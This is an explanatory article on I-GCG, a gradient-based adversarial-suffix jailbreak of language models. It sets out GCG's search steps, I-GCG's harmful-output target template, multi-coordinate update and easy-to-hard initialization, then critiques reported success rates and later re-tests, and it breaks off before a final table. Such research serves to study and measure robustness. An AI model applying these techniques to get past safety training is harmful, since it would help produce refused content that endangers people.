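# I-GCG: an improved adversarial-suffix attack on language models and what it shows about safety training

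## What is an adversarial suffix, and how does GCG find one?

I-GCG is an automated method for jailbreaking language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Here the input is the request followed by an adversarial suffix, which is a string of tokens, often unreadable, that a computer search has selected to make the model comply. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents I-GCG as a set of improvements to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this kind. GCG dates from July 2023, and I-GCG keeps most of its procedure.

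### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each vocabulary entry is as the next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the probability of its first token, multiplied by that of its second given the first, and so on. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate this product for any passage, including one that the model would almost never write unprompted.

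A model that has only learned to predict internet text may well continue a harmful request with a helpful answer. Developers therefore add safety training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse such requests. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists two common techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample answers of the kind its developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that score well with a second model, which was trained on people's comparisons between answers. Both techniques change the probabilities of different replies, so that the model's reply to a harmful request is most likely to open with an apology, and a helpful opening is improbable but still possible.

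People first found ways around a model's refusals by hand. They told the model to play a character without scruples, told it not to use the usual words of refusal, or wrote the request in a cipher that it could read but that its safety training had not covered. These tricks took ingenuity and often stopped working. Earlier attempts to automate the search had mostly failed on safety-trained chat models, so Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed GCG to automate it for these models, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

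A GCG attacker only adds tokens to the end of the user's message. The attacker doesn't change the wording of the request or the rest of the prompt. In a chat product, the rest of the prompt includes the operator's instructions before the message and a marker after it that opens the model's turn.

To choose those tokens, the attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because the search uses them to compute gradients. This makes GCG a white-box attack. NIST's general definition of white-box is stricter and requires full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but NIST also treats any model with downloadable weights as open to white-box attack. If a company offers its model only through a website or a programming interface, outsiders don't have the weights and must mount a "black-box" attack, using only queries and the model's answers. They can still find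 a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one, which researchers call transfer. NIST gives this as its reason for regarding open-weight models as a route to attacks on closed systems.

### The optimization problem

Write S for the suffix. The attacker fixes in advance a target response, the opening words of a compliant answer, and looks for the S of a given length that minimizes the loss

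L(S) = −log p(target response | request + S)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term for each token of the target. If the target response has a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 1.

This formula covers only the first few words of the response and doesn't measure harm. The attack depends on the model to supply the rest. An attacker could instead use a complete harmful answer as the target, but Zou and colleagues had two objections to this. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote may be unlikely for this model. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a single suffix that would work on many. So they built every target response from the same template, an affirmative word ("Sure") followed by a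 restatement of the request.

An opening that agrees to the request makes the rest of the answer more likely because the model predicts each new token from all the text before it, including its own output. In ordinary text, a sentence that agrees to a request and announces the answer is nearly always followed by the answer. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode" once it has begun this way. They offer this as an intuition, supported by the attack's success, and it does not always hold.

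The target also restates the user's request, which ties the model's agreement to the harmful request. If the target were only the affirmative word, the search could succeed with a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke, since that would also produce a "Sure".

Asking the model in plain English to begin with the affirmative phrase rarely works, so attackers look for something stronger. When Zou and colleagues added that instruction, it worked on 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 13.1% of requests to GPT-4, and never on the Claude and PaLM models they tried.

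### One step of the search

GCG typically works with a suffix of 20 tokens and starts from a row of exclamation marks. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10^90 suffixes of that length, far too many to try. About 640,000 suffixes differ from the current one in a single token, and scoring them all would mean running the model that many times for one small improvement. GCG therefore scores only some of them.

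1. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. This gives every token in the vocabulary an estimate of how much the loss would fall if that token stood there.
2. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves a shortlist of 5,120 one-token changes.
3. From this shortlist it draws a random batch of 512 changes, applies each one separately to the current suffix, and runs the model on all 512 results to get their true losses.
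4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step begins.

The 2023 experiments used these settings and ran each search for 500 steps, scoring about 256,000 candidates. The published algorithm compares the candidates only with one another, not with the suffix they came from, so a step can raise the loss slightly.

The third item takes nearly all the computing time, but GCG needs it because the gradient is a slope, which is reliable only near the current token. Mathematically, the token at a given position is a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one in the slot for that token and zeros everywhere else. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if another slot rose slightly above zero. A real replacement moves the one from one slot to another in a single jump, and the slope can change a great deal over that distance. So GCG uses the gradient to choose a few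 hundred tokens to try, but it has to run the model to find out which of them help.

Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to construct attacks that feed the model arbitrary numbers in place of tokens. But those numbers usually don't correspond to any actual text, and public chat services accept only text.

Most of these techniques had been published before GCG. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also used gradients to make a shortlist and then scored the candidates exactly, but it first chose one position and considered replacements only there. GCG lets the candidates in a batch change any position in the suffix. The effect of this seemingly minor change surprised GCG's inventors. On a test in which the attack had to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, output an exact string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%, with the same number of model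 runs per step.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, to test the attack. Half of it consists of harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly. The other half, which later papers use far more, consists of harmful instructions for the model to follow. Zou and colleagues report 500 instructions, while Jia and colleagues count 520. Jia and colleagues removed duplicates and chose 50 for their main comparison.

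The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which evaluators judge that the attack produced a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on how they judge. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and acknowledged that judging this may need a human reader. A quicker method is to search the answer for stock phrases of refusal and count a success if there are none, but this also counts evasive or useless answers as successes. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG had an ASR of 93.3% against one small model by such a phrase check, and 62.6% when the language model GPT-4o judged the same attack. Jia and colleagues used a phrase check, then a ChatGPT-3.5 judge on whatever passed, then a manual review.

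When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has much stronger safety training. AutoPrompt did nearly as well in this test, at 95% and 45%.

GCG can also search for a universal suffix, a single suffix that works on many requests, by minimizing the sum of their losses. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far. After training on 25 requests, one suffix succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Llama 2, this shared suffix did considerably better than suffixes tailored to individual requests. A plausible explanation is that a suffix that already works on one request is a good starting point for the next, an idea that I-GCG later used directly.

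Transfer to closed models attracted the most attention. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models, then tested them on commercial systems with 388 requests.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
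| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The scoring in the last column favors the attack, since the attacker gets several tries at each request, and for PaLM-2 the evaluators also looked at eight answers per try. The paper's running text gives a different figure for GPT-4, 53.6%. Zou and colleagues suspected that the OpenAI figures overstate how well suffixes transfer in general, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled its target. They also saw transfer get worse late in a long search, even though the loss on the open models was still falling slightly, so a suffix can fit the models it was optimized on too closely.

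These results are now out of date for the particular models tested. The team warned the companies before publishing and expected its printed examples to stop working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now apply adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them) to almost all state-of-the-art models, and they increasingly place filters around the model. Attackers still succeed at a high rate but need significantly more effort than before, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

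### The two weaknesses that I-GCG addresses

GCG can find a suffix that makes the model give the target response but still doesn't get it to help. Jia and colleagues give an example in which the model began with the exact target response, then refused in the next sentence. This suffix scores very well on GCG's loss, which measures only the target response. Running the search for more steps would not fix this, because the problem is the choice of target.

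GCG's other weakness is speed. Each step changes at most one of the suffix's 20 tokens, so a suffix that needs many changes needs many steps. Jia and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat with a limit of 1,000 steps per request. It succeeded on 54% of requests and took 510 steps on average, at 5.4 seconds a step. The run took 38.3 hours, or about 46 minutes for each of the 50 requests. The average step count includes failed searches, which account for about 460 of the 510 steps if they all ran to the limit.

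I-GCG adds a new target template, steps that can replace several tokens at once, and a starting suffix taken from an easier request. Xiaojun Jia, Tianyu Pang and their six co-authors worked at Nanyang Technological University and Sea AI Lab in Singapore, the University of Oxford, and Sun Yat-sen University in Shenzhen. They released the paper in May 2024, made the code public, and presented it as a poster at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

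## What does I-GCG change, and what does each change contribute?

Jia and colleagues measured the effect of I-GCG's three changes to GCG in an ablation study, which switches parts of a method on and off to see what each contributes. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 50 requests from AdvBench, so each request counts for two percentage points.

| Changes made to GCG | ASR | Average steps | Total hours |
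|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 | 38.3 |
| Target template | 82% | 955 | 71.6 |
| Multi-coordinate update | 72% | 418 | 31.9 or 38.3 |
| Easy-to-hard initialization | 68% | 180 | 13.5 |
| Template and update | 82% | not reported | not reported |
| Update and initialization | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| All three | 100% | 55 | 4.2 |

The ablation does not test any pairs of changes. The two pairs in the table come from other experiments in the paper, which has no result for the template combined with the initialization.

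### The target template

I-GCG adds a short statement to the target response in which the model describes its own output as harmful. The statement goes between the affirmative word and the restated request. The loss formula stays the same. Each search uses only one template, and the main experiments all use the same wording, although the paper describes its templates as "diverse".

The new template is meant to prevent failures where a model gives the target response and then refuses. Jia and colleagues argue that GCG's target contains too little information to lead the search to a suffix that actually jailbreaks the model. They don't test why the extra statement helps, but a plausible reason is that a refusal fits badly after a sentence announcing harmful output.

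On its own, the template raised the ASR from 54% to 82%, the largest gain from any single change. It also nearly doubled the average number of steps, to 955 out of a permitted 1,000. The nine failed searches contribute at most 180 steps to that average, so the 41 successful ones must have averaged about 945. By the same arithmetic, plain GCG's 27 successes averaged only about 93 steps. The new target is evidently much harder to reach, and some of the nine failures might have succeeded in a longer run, since so many successes came close to the limit.

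A safety-trained model is unlikely to call its own output harmful, so this response is harder for the suffix to elicit. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAO-Attack* that this conflict with safety training may even lower success rates.

### Does the template's content matter, or only its length?

A longer target might help simply because the model has to write more compliant text before it can refuse. To test whether the wording matters, Jia and colleagues varied the inserted statement and kept the rest of I-GCG the same. The ASR was 92% with no statement and 100% with the standard wording. It was also 100% with each of five variants in which the model calls its actions, answers or information risky or dangerous, and with two statements that don't mention harm but promise to answer any request. Two statements in which the model calls its response safe or secure reached 86% and 88%.

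One of the reassuring statements differs from the standard one only in its final adjective, so the two are almost the same length, yet the ASR differed by 12 points. Length alone can't explain that difference, so this is fairly good evidence that content matters.

These differences come from only a few requests, however. The gap between 86% and 100% is seven requests. If the two wordings worked equally well, all seven would favor the same one only about one time in 64. The gap between 92% and 100% is four requests, which would all fall on the same side one time in eight. So the experiment gives good reason to think that admitting harm works better than reassurance, and weaker reason to think that it works better than no statement. It doesn't show that reassurance makes the attack less successful, since only two or three requests separate the reassuring templates from no template.

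The success of the two promises also suggests that the word "harmful" isn't essential. The statements that worked all make a refusal an awkward continuation. A model that has just called its response safe, however, can refuse or give a harmless answer without contradicting itself. This interpretation fits the results, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

The starting suffix is a possible confounder. The one printed in the paper contains fragments of the standard template's wording, which would give searches for that template a head start. The paper doesn't specify whether each alternative template had its own starting suffix.

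### The multi-coordinate update

At each step, GCG keeps only its best one-token change, even if several others would also have lowered the loss. I-GCG tries to combine several of these changes in a single step.

Jia and colleagues draw 256 candidates per step, half as many as Zou and colleagues. The algorithm ranks them by loss, takes the best seven, and builds seven merged suffixes from them. The first contains only the best change, the second the best two, and so on up to all seven. The algorithm then computes the loss of each merged suffix and keeps the one with the lowest. A step can therefore replace from one to seven tokens.

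In the paper's notation, Ŝ₀ is the current suffix, Ŝᵢ is the candidate ranked i-th, and S̃ᵢ is the i-th merged suffix. The rule for the token at position j is

S̃ᵢ[j] = Ŝᵢ[j] if Ŝᵢ[j] ≠ Ŝ₀[j], and otherwise S̃ᵢ₋₁[j]

In words, each merged suffix copies the previous one and adds the next change on the list.

Here is an invented example with a suffix of five tokens, all of them K, and a loss of 2.00. Suppose the four best changes are these:

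| Rank | One-token change | Loss with this change alone | Merged suffix | Loss of merged suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 2 becomes M | 1.70 | K M K K K | 1.70 |
| 2 | Position 4 becomes R | 1.75 | K M K R K | 1.45 |
| 3 | Position 5 becomes T | 1.80 | K M K R T | 1.60 |
| 4 | Position 1 becomes W | 1.90 | W M K R T | 1.50 |

GCG would choose K M K K K, with a loss of 1.70. I-GCG chooses K M K R K, with a loss of 1.45. M and R lower the loss by 0.30 and 0.25 separately and by 0.55 together, so their gains add up exactly. But T, which lowers the loss by 0.20 on its own, raises it from 1.45 to 1.60 when added to a suffix that already contains R. This can happen because the model processes the suffix as a whole, so the effect of one token depends on the others. The algorithm therefore has to score the merged suffixes instead of adding up the separate gains.

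The example also shows that I-GCG leaves some combinations of changes untested. W M K R K might well have been better than any of the four merges, but the algorithm never tries it because T, once added, stays in every later merge. Seven changes at seven different positions allow 127 combinations, and I-GCG scores seven of them.

The rule also overwrites a better change with a lower-ranked one when both affect the same position. If each of the seven changes fell at a random one of the 20 positions, this would happen at least once about 70% of the time.

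The update evaluates seven more suffixes on top of 256, an increase of about 3%, and the measured time per step rose only from 5.407 to 5.495 seconds. Since the first merged suffix is the one GCG would have chosen from the same batch, the update can't do worse than GCG on any single step. This guarantee doesn't extend to a whole search, because the two methods soon arrive at different suffixes.

In the ablation, the update alone raised the ASR from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of steps over 50 requests by 18%, from 510 to 418. The saving was much larger in the test used to choose the number seven, which covered one randomly chosen request. There, a search that merged up to seven changes converged in about 400 steps, a fifth of the roughly 2,000 that GCG needed. However, the ablation had a limit of 1,000 steps, so we can't tell how long GCG would have needed on the requests where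 it failed.

The best evidence for the update comes from repeating the comparison with different shortlist sizes. With 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens per position, GCG's ASR was 42%, 50%, 54% and 46%. With the update, it was 68%, 74%, 72% and 70%. The gains ranged from 18 to 26 points, and the smallest was at 256, the setting used in the ablation. *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of more than 30 attack algorithms, found a smaller advantage on a different task, and almost none after tuning both methods.

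### Easy-to-hard initialization

Jia and colleagues found that the suffix GCG starts from affects how quickly the loss falls. They tested this on one request with four starting suffixes, each a different symbol repeated. They also found that some kinds of request are easier to attack than others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and three other models, the loss fell faster for requests about fraud than for requests for pornography.

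I-GCG begins with one easy request, from the fraud category. It searches for up to 1,000 steps from GCG's usual row of exclamation marks, then uses the resulting suffix as the starting point for every other request, searching for up to 500 steps each. This works because the target responses differ only in the restated request. In the three final suffixes that the paper prints, the second half is nearly the same as in the suffix they started from, and most of the changes are in the first half.

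The initialization alone achieved a 68% ASR in an average of 180 steps. That average is flattered by a limit of 500 steps, compared with GCG's 1,000. If the 16 failed searches had each run for 1,000 steps without success, the average would have been 340, still well below GCG's 510, and the extra steps could not have lowered the ASR. The preprint gave an average of 64 steps for the same row, which can't include the 16 failures, because at 500 steps each they alone add 160 to the average. Jia and colleagues probably left the failed searches out of the earlier figure.

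This row may not isolate the initialization. The paper describes using I-GCG, including its template, to find the starting suffix. If the ablation used that suffix, its result partly reflects the template's influence. The same would apply to the 92% that I-GCG achieved without a template.

Despite the name, the starting request doesn't have to be easy. With all three changes in place, starting from an easy request took 55 steps on average, a random request 78 and a hard one 112, and the ASR was 100% each time. Most of the benefit seems to come from starting with a suffix that already works on another request. The suffix for an easy request should also take less time to find.

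*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) introduced the same idea at about the same time and called it self-transfer. Its attack puts the request inside a long handwritten prompt and improves a suffix by random search. Each iteration changes a few neighboring tokens at random and keeps the change if the first word of the target response becomes more likely. The search needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the handwritten prompt alone never succeeded. Adding random search raised the ASR to 50%, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%.

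I-GCG also reaches 100% with its initialization, and 82% without it. Comparing that 82% with random search's 50% is too loose to show that I-GCG's other techniques are better than random search, although Jia and colleagues take the gap as evidence that they are. The 50% matches the figure that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported from their own experiments, in which the model had a system prompt telling it to be safe and an answer counted only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10. I-GCG can also test more suffixes, and it uses gradients to choose them. It can score over 250,000 in 1,000 steps, while random search tests one new suffix per iteration, with up to 10,000 iterations and 10 restarts, or at most about 100,000 suffixes per request.

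Two groups using different search methods both found that reusing a successful suffix (self-transfer) raised their attack success rate to 100% on this model. That agreement is more informative than the gap between the two papers. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues found self-transfer ineffective against R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG.

### The three changes together

With all three changes, I-GCG succeeded on all 50 requests in an average of 55 steps, or about five minutes per request. Removing the template reduced the number of successes to 46, and removing the initialization reduced it to 41, so the finished attack's success rate depends more on the initialization than on the template. Jia and colleagues conclude that the template contributes more to the success rate and the other two changes more to speed, which is a fair reading of the results from adding one change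 at a time to GCG. But the template looks so important in those results partly because it makes the attack succeed on requests where a better starting point would also have worked.

The multi-coordinate update's contribution to the full method is harder to judge. Adding it to plain GCG made the attack succeed on nine more requests, but adding it to the template left the ASR at 82%. It may still have reduced the number of steps needed with the template, but the paper doesn't report step counts for that comparison. Measuring what the update adds to the full method would require a run with the template and the initialization but without the update.

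The total running time should equal the average number of steps times the seconds per step times the 50 requests. For GCG this gives 510 × 5.407 × 50 seconds, or 38.3 hours, which matches the reported time. For the multi-coordinate update it gives 418 × 5.495 × 50 seconds, or 31.9 hours. The paper reports 31.9 hours in one table but 38.3 hours in the ablation table, probably copied from the GCG entry two rows above.

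For the full method, 55 × 5.495 × 50 seconds comes to 4.2 hours, which matches the reported figure. That figure therefore excludes the search that produced the starting suffix, which could take up to 1,000 steps, or about 1.5 hours. Including it would bring the total to as much as 5.7 hours and reduce the reported ninefold speedup to just under sevenfold. An attacker runs this search only once per model, so it matters less as the number of requests grows.

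I-GCG saves time almost entirely by avoiding failed searches, which took up most of GCG's running time. GCG's 27 successful searches took about 93 steps each, compared with an average of 55 for I-GCG, and those 27 were presumably for the easier requests.

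## How often does I-GCG succeed, and do later tests agree?

Jia and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for I-GCG on every undefended model they attacked directly. Later tests found lower rates, some as low as 45%, but nearly all of these tests left out the easy-to-hard initialization, one of the attack's three parts.

### The reported results

The main comparison uses the 50 AdvBench requests, and each answer has to pass the phrase check, the ChatGPT-3.5 judge and the manual review. The phrase check looks for more than 30 phrases typical of refusals. The judge is instructed to reject answers that are vague or very short, and answers that contain no code when the request involves programming.

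Each check can only remove successes, so the procedure is fairly strict. The phrase list even includes ordinary words such as "cannot" and "illegal", which a harmful answer could easily contain. Jia and colleagues don't report who did the manual review or what criteria the reviewers used.

They also tested larger and newer models, and took 50 random requests from each of two other benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

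| Model | Requests | GCG | I-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvBench | 98% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | AdvBench | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AdvBench | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 54% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | AdvBench | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | AdvBench | 30% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | AdvBench | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma | AdvBench | 62% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | HarmBench | 34% | 100% |
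| Llama-2-7B-Chat | JailbreakBench | 44% | 100% |

Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral are weak tests of I-GCG because GCG already succeeded on nearly every request. Xu and colleagues point out that, according to its documentation, Mistral has no built-in mechanism for rejecting harmful requests. The Llama and Gemma models are a better test. In the paper's comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, seven attacks other than GCG and I-GCG had attack success rates between 4% and 56%.

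I-GCG also scored 100% on requests from the NeurIPS 2023 Red Teaming Track, a competition in making models produce harmful output. Jia and colleagues compare it only with the three baselines that the organizers supplied, which scored 0.1% to 0.2%, and give no result for GCG or any competitor's entry. They also changed I-GCG for this test, using a suffix of 40 tokens instead of 20 and a more elaborate target template. The result shows that I-GCG can work within the competition's limit of 256 characters per suffix, but not how much better it is than a strong competing attack.

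### What a score of 50 out of 50 can show

An attack that works on all 50 requests in a sample may still fail on others. If its true success rate were 93%, it would succeed on all 50 randomly chosen requests about 3% of the time (0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.027). The usual 95% confidence interval for 50 out of 50 therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. For GCG's 27 successes out of 50 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it runs from about 39% to 68%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain I-GCG's advantage on that model. On Vicuna-7B, the attacks' results differ by one request.

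These intervals assume that the 50 requests are a random sample, but Jia and colleagues chose requests they considered representative. I-GCG scored 100% in all ten rows of the table, which makes a true rate as low as 93% less likely. However, most of those rows presumably use the same 50 requests, and all of them use the same checks, so a bias in either would affect many of the results at once.

The GCG figures are much less certain than the intervals suggest. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, collected five published ASRs for GCG on Llama-2-7B and AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They attribute the range mainly to randomness in GCG's search. Differences in experimental setup probably matter more, since each rate is an average over many requests. The 88% comes from Zou and colleagues, probably from their experiments with one shared suffix, since they reached only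 56% when they searched for a separate suffix for each request.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran GCG, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B it did about as well as sending the request with no suffix. Jia and colleagues report success rates for GCG of 58% on Llama-3 and 62% on Gemma. The later test used suffixes of at most ten tokens and stopped searches that had stalled, which may account for some of the difference. Jia and colleagues evidently didn't exaggerate their improvement by using an unusually weak version of GCG. Their 54% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat is above three of the five published rates and close to Zou and colleagues' 56%.

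### How the counting rule changes the rate

Researchers differ in how many attempts they allow an attack for each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using a published comparison of GCG with an attack that only changes the settings for sampling the model's answers. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the sampling attack scored 89% and GCG 31%. The experimenters used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the sampling attack's 392 answers to each request, but GCG had only one answer, from the last suffix in its search.

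If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Repeated attempts can therefore raise any attack's ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 160 requests, using no attack and a setting that makes the output highly random. They got at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. But many of those requests were barely harmful, so this figure is weak evidence of how Llama 2 would respond to AdvBench.

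I-GCG's ASR also seems to count the best of many attempts. Jia and colleagues timed each search until it produced a jailbreak or ran out of steps, so their software must have tested suffixes along the way. That gives I-GCG up to 500 chances per request, although it needed only 55 steps on average. This may also explain how every answer could pass such a strict phrase filter, since the search could continue after a failed answer until another one passed. The paper doesn't specify which of the three checks the software applied during the search.

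This way of counting is reasonable for a white-box attack, since an attacker with a copy of the model can test as many suffixes as they like. It also doesn't favor I-GCG over GCG within the paper, where GCG had up to 1,000 steps. But it makes I-GCG's 100% success rate hard to compare with rates from papers that test only the final suffix.

Errors by the judge can distort a comparison too. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for the rate that a study should expect to observe:

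observed ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it counts as successes. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, the observed ASR is 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, the observed ASR is 46%. The second model looks considerably safer, yet the judge is right 80% of the time on both and the attack works equally well against them.

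Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes are especially likely to lead to false successes, because they can cause a model to produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer. The manual review in the I-GCG evaluation is a strength because it should catch most of these cases.

A single ASR also describes only one configuration of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine configurations of PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites requests to another. Against Mistral-7B, the best configuration had an ASR of 69%, well above the average of 39.7%. But 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one configuration, so an attacker who tried all nine could achieve more than the best single result suggests. Maple and colleagues say GCG's results also depend on its settings, including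 suffix length, number of steps and random seed, but they didn't test GCG.

They propose a measure of this sensitivity, (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR, which is 0 when every configuration works equally well. It is 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral-7B, but only about 0.03 for the eleven versions of the target that Jia and colleagues tried with I-GCG. I-GCG therefore isn't very sensitive to the wording of the target, at least when it starts from a good suffix. The paper doesn't report repeat runs with different random seeds, so it doesn't directly show how much the results vary by chance.

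### The re-test by Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues compared I-GCG with their own attack, TAO-Attack. Their first table reports a 100% success rate for I-GCG on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, but this is probably not a replication. The same table has 20 figures for seven other attacks, and all 20 match Jia and colleagues' results to the percentage point, though they aren't marked as taken from earlier papers. Independent runs of randomized attacks would almost certainly have differed somewhere.

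Since both I-GCG and TAO-Attack scored 100% in that table, Xu and colleagues made the test harder. They allowed 1,000 steps and started every search from the same fixed suffix, which removed I-GCG's easy-to-hard initialization but kept its other two changes.

| Model and requests | Number of requests | I-GCG from a fixed suffix | Average steps | Full I-GCG in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
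| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AdvBench | 50 | 68% | 604 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, AdvBench | 50 | 80% | 406 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AdvBench | 50 | 100% | 66 | not tested |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | probably 15 or 30 | 53% | 704 | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | probably 15 or 30 | 73% | 600 | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, HarmBench | 20 | 45% | 792 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HarmBench | 20 | 100% | 26 | not tested |

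The sample size of 15 for the 13B models is inferred from the percentages, since 8 and 11 successes out of 15 would give 53% and 73%. The searches on these models averaged more than the 500 steps that I-GCG is normally allowed after its initialization, so they very likely started from a fixed suffix too.

The samples are small. The 45% on HarmBench is nine successes out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 68%. Even so, the shortfall from 100% on the Llama 2 models is too large to be due to chance.

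Much of the gap must come from removing the initialization, because Jia and colleagues got only 82% on Llama-2-7B-Chat without it. The difference between 82% and 68% is seven requests out of 50, which could be chance. The choice of fixed starting suffix seems to matter little. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xu and colleagues started from three different repeated symbols, and I-GCG's ASR was 65%, 60% and 65%.

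However, the initialization can't explain the results for Mistral and Vicuna-13B. I-GCG scored 80% on Mistral and 73% on Vicuna-13B when it started from a fixed suffix, while Jia and colleagues had reported 92% and 98% for plain GCG, which also starts from a fixed suffix. Either I-GCG's template makes the attack worse on these models when it starts this way, or the two teams ran or judged the attacks differently.

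There is some evidence that the two tests ran the method differently. Xu and colleagues added the harmful-output template to plain GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and succeeded on 55% of requests in an average of 702 steps, while Jia and colleagues originally reported 82% in 955 steps. The re-test's percentages suggest that it used 20 requests. If each failed search ran for 1,000 steps, successful searches took about 460 steps in the re-test and 945 in the original. These times shouldn't differ by a factor of two if both tests ran the same method faithfully.

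Xu and colleagues also used a stronger judge, giving the same judging instructions to GPT-4 Turbo instead of ChatGPT-3.5. They found that I-GCG often produced what they call pseudo-harmful outputs, in which the model gives the target response and then adds disclaimers or harmless content. A stronger judge may reject more of these outputs, although Jia and colleagues' manual review should have removed them too.

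In a final experiment, Xu and colleagues added parts of I-GCG to their own attack, TAO-Attack, which had an ASR of 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding the harmful-output template cut the ASR to 65% and nearly tripled the average number of steps, from 243 to 716. Adding the multi-coordinate update instead cut the ASR to 85%. If there were 20 requests, the attack failed on seven with the template, which is unlikely to be chance. It failed on three with the update, but even if the update had no effect, all three failures would fall in the same version of the attack one time in four.

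Xu and colleagues take this as support for their view that the template conflicts with safety training. The step counts fit that view, as do those in the original ablation. But TAO-Attack already discourages a refusal after the target response, so the template made the search harder without solving a problem that TAO-Attack still had. Plain GCG has no such protection, so the template could still help there. Similarly, Xu and colleagues think that changing several tokens at once disrupts TAO-Attack's switching between two objectives during a search. I-GCG has only one objective, so this problem would not arise there.

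Xu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they were comparing I-GCG with their own attack. They tried several settings for their attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the comparison, but ran I-GCG with its published settings. Jia and colleagues had the same interest when they tested GCG. The re-test is good evidence that I-GCG needs its initialization to reach 100% on Llama 2, and it raises doubts about how much the template helps. It doesn't refute the 100% reported for the full method, since none of these experiments ran it on the Llama 2 models.

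### A comparison with equal computing power

Jia and colleagues let each attack run up to the limit in its original paper, so total time on Llama-2-7B-Chat ranged from 2.2 hours for one attack to 38.3 hours for GCG. *Claudini* is a more controlled comparison of 33 methods, each allowed the same 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per search.

Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model output ten random tokens, with no harmful request or other text from the user. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the results depend only on how well each method searches. I-GCG's template has no role here, which leaves only the multi-coordinate update. This is presumably why *Claudini* lists Jia and colleagues' method as "MC-GCG". The figures below are average losses on targets that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, and lower is better.

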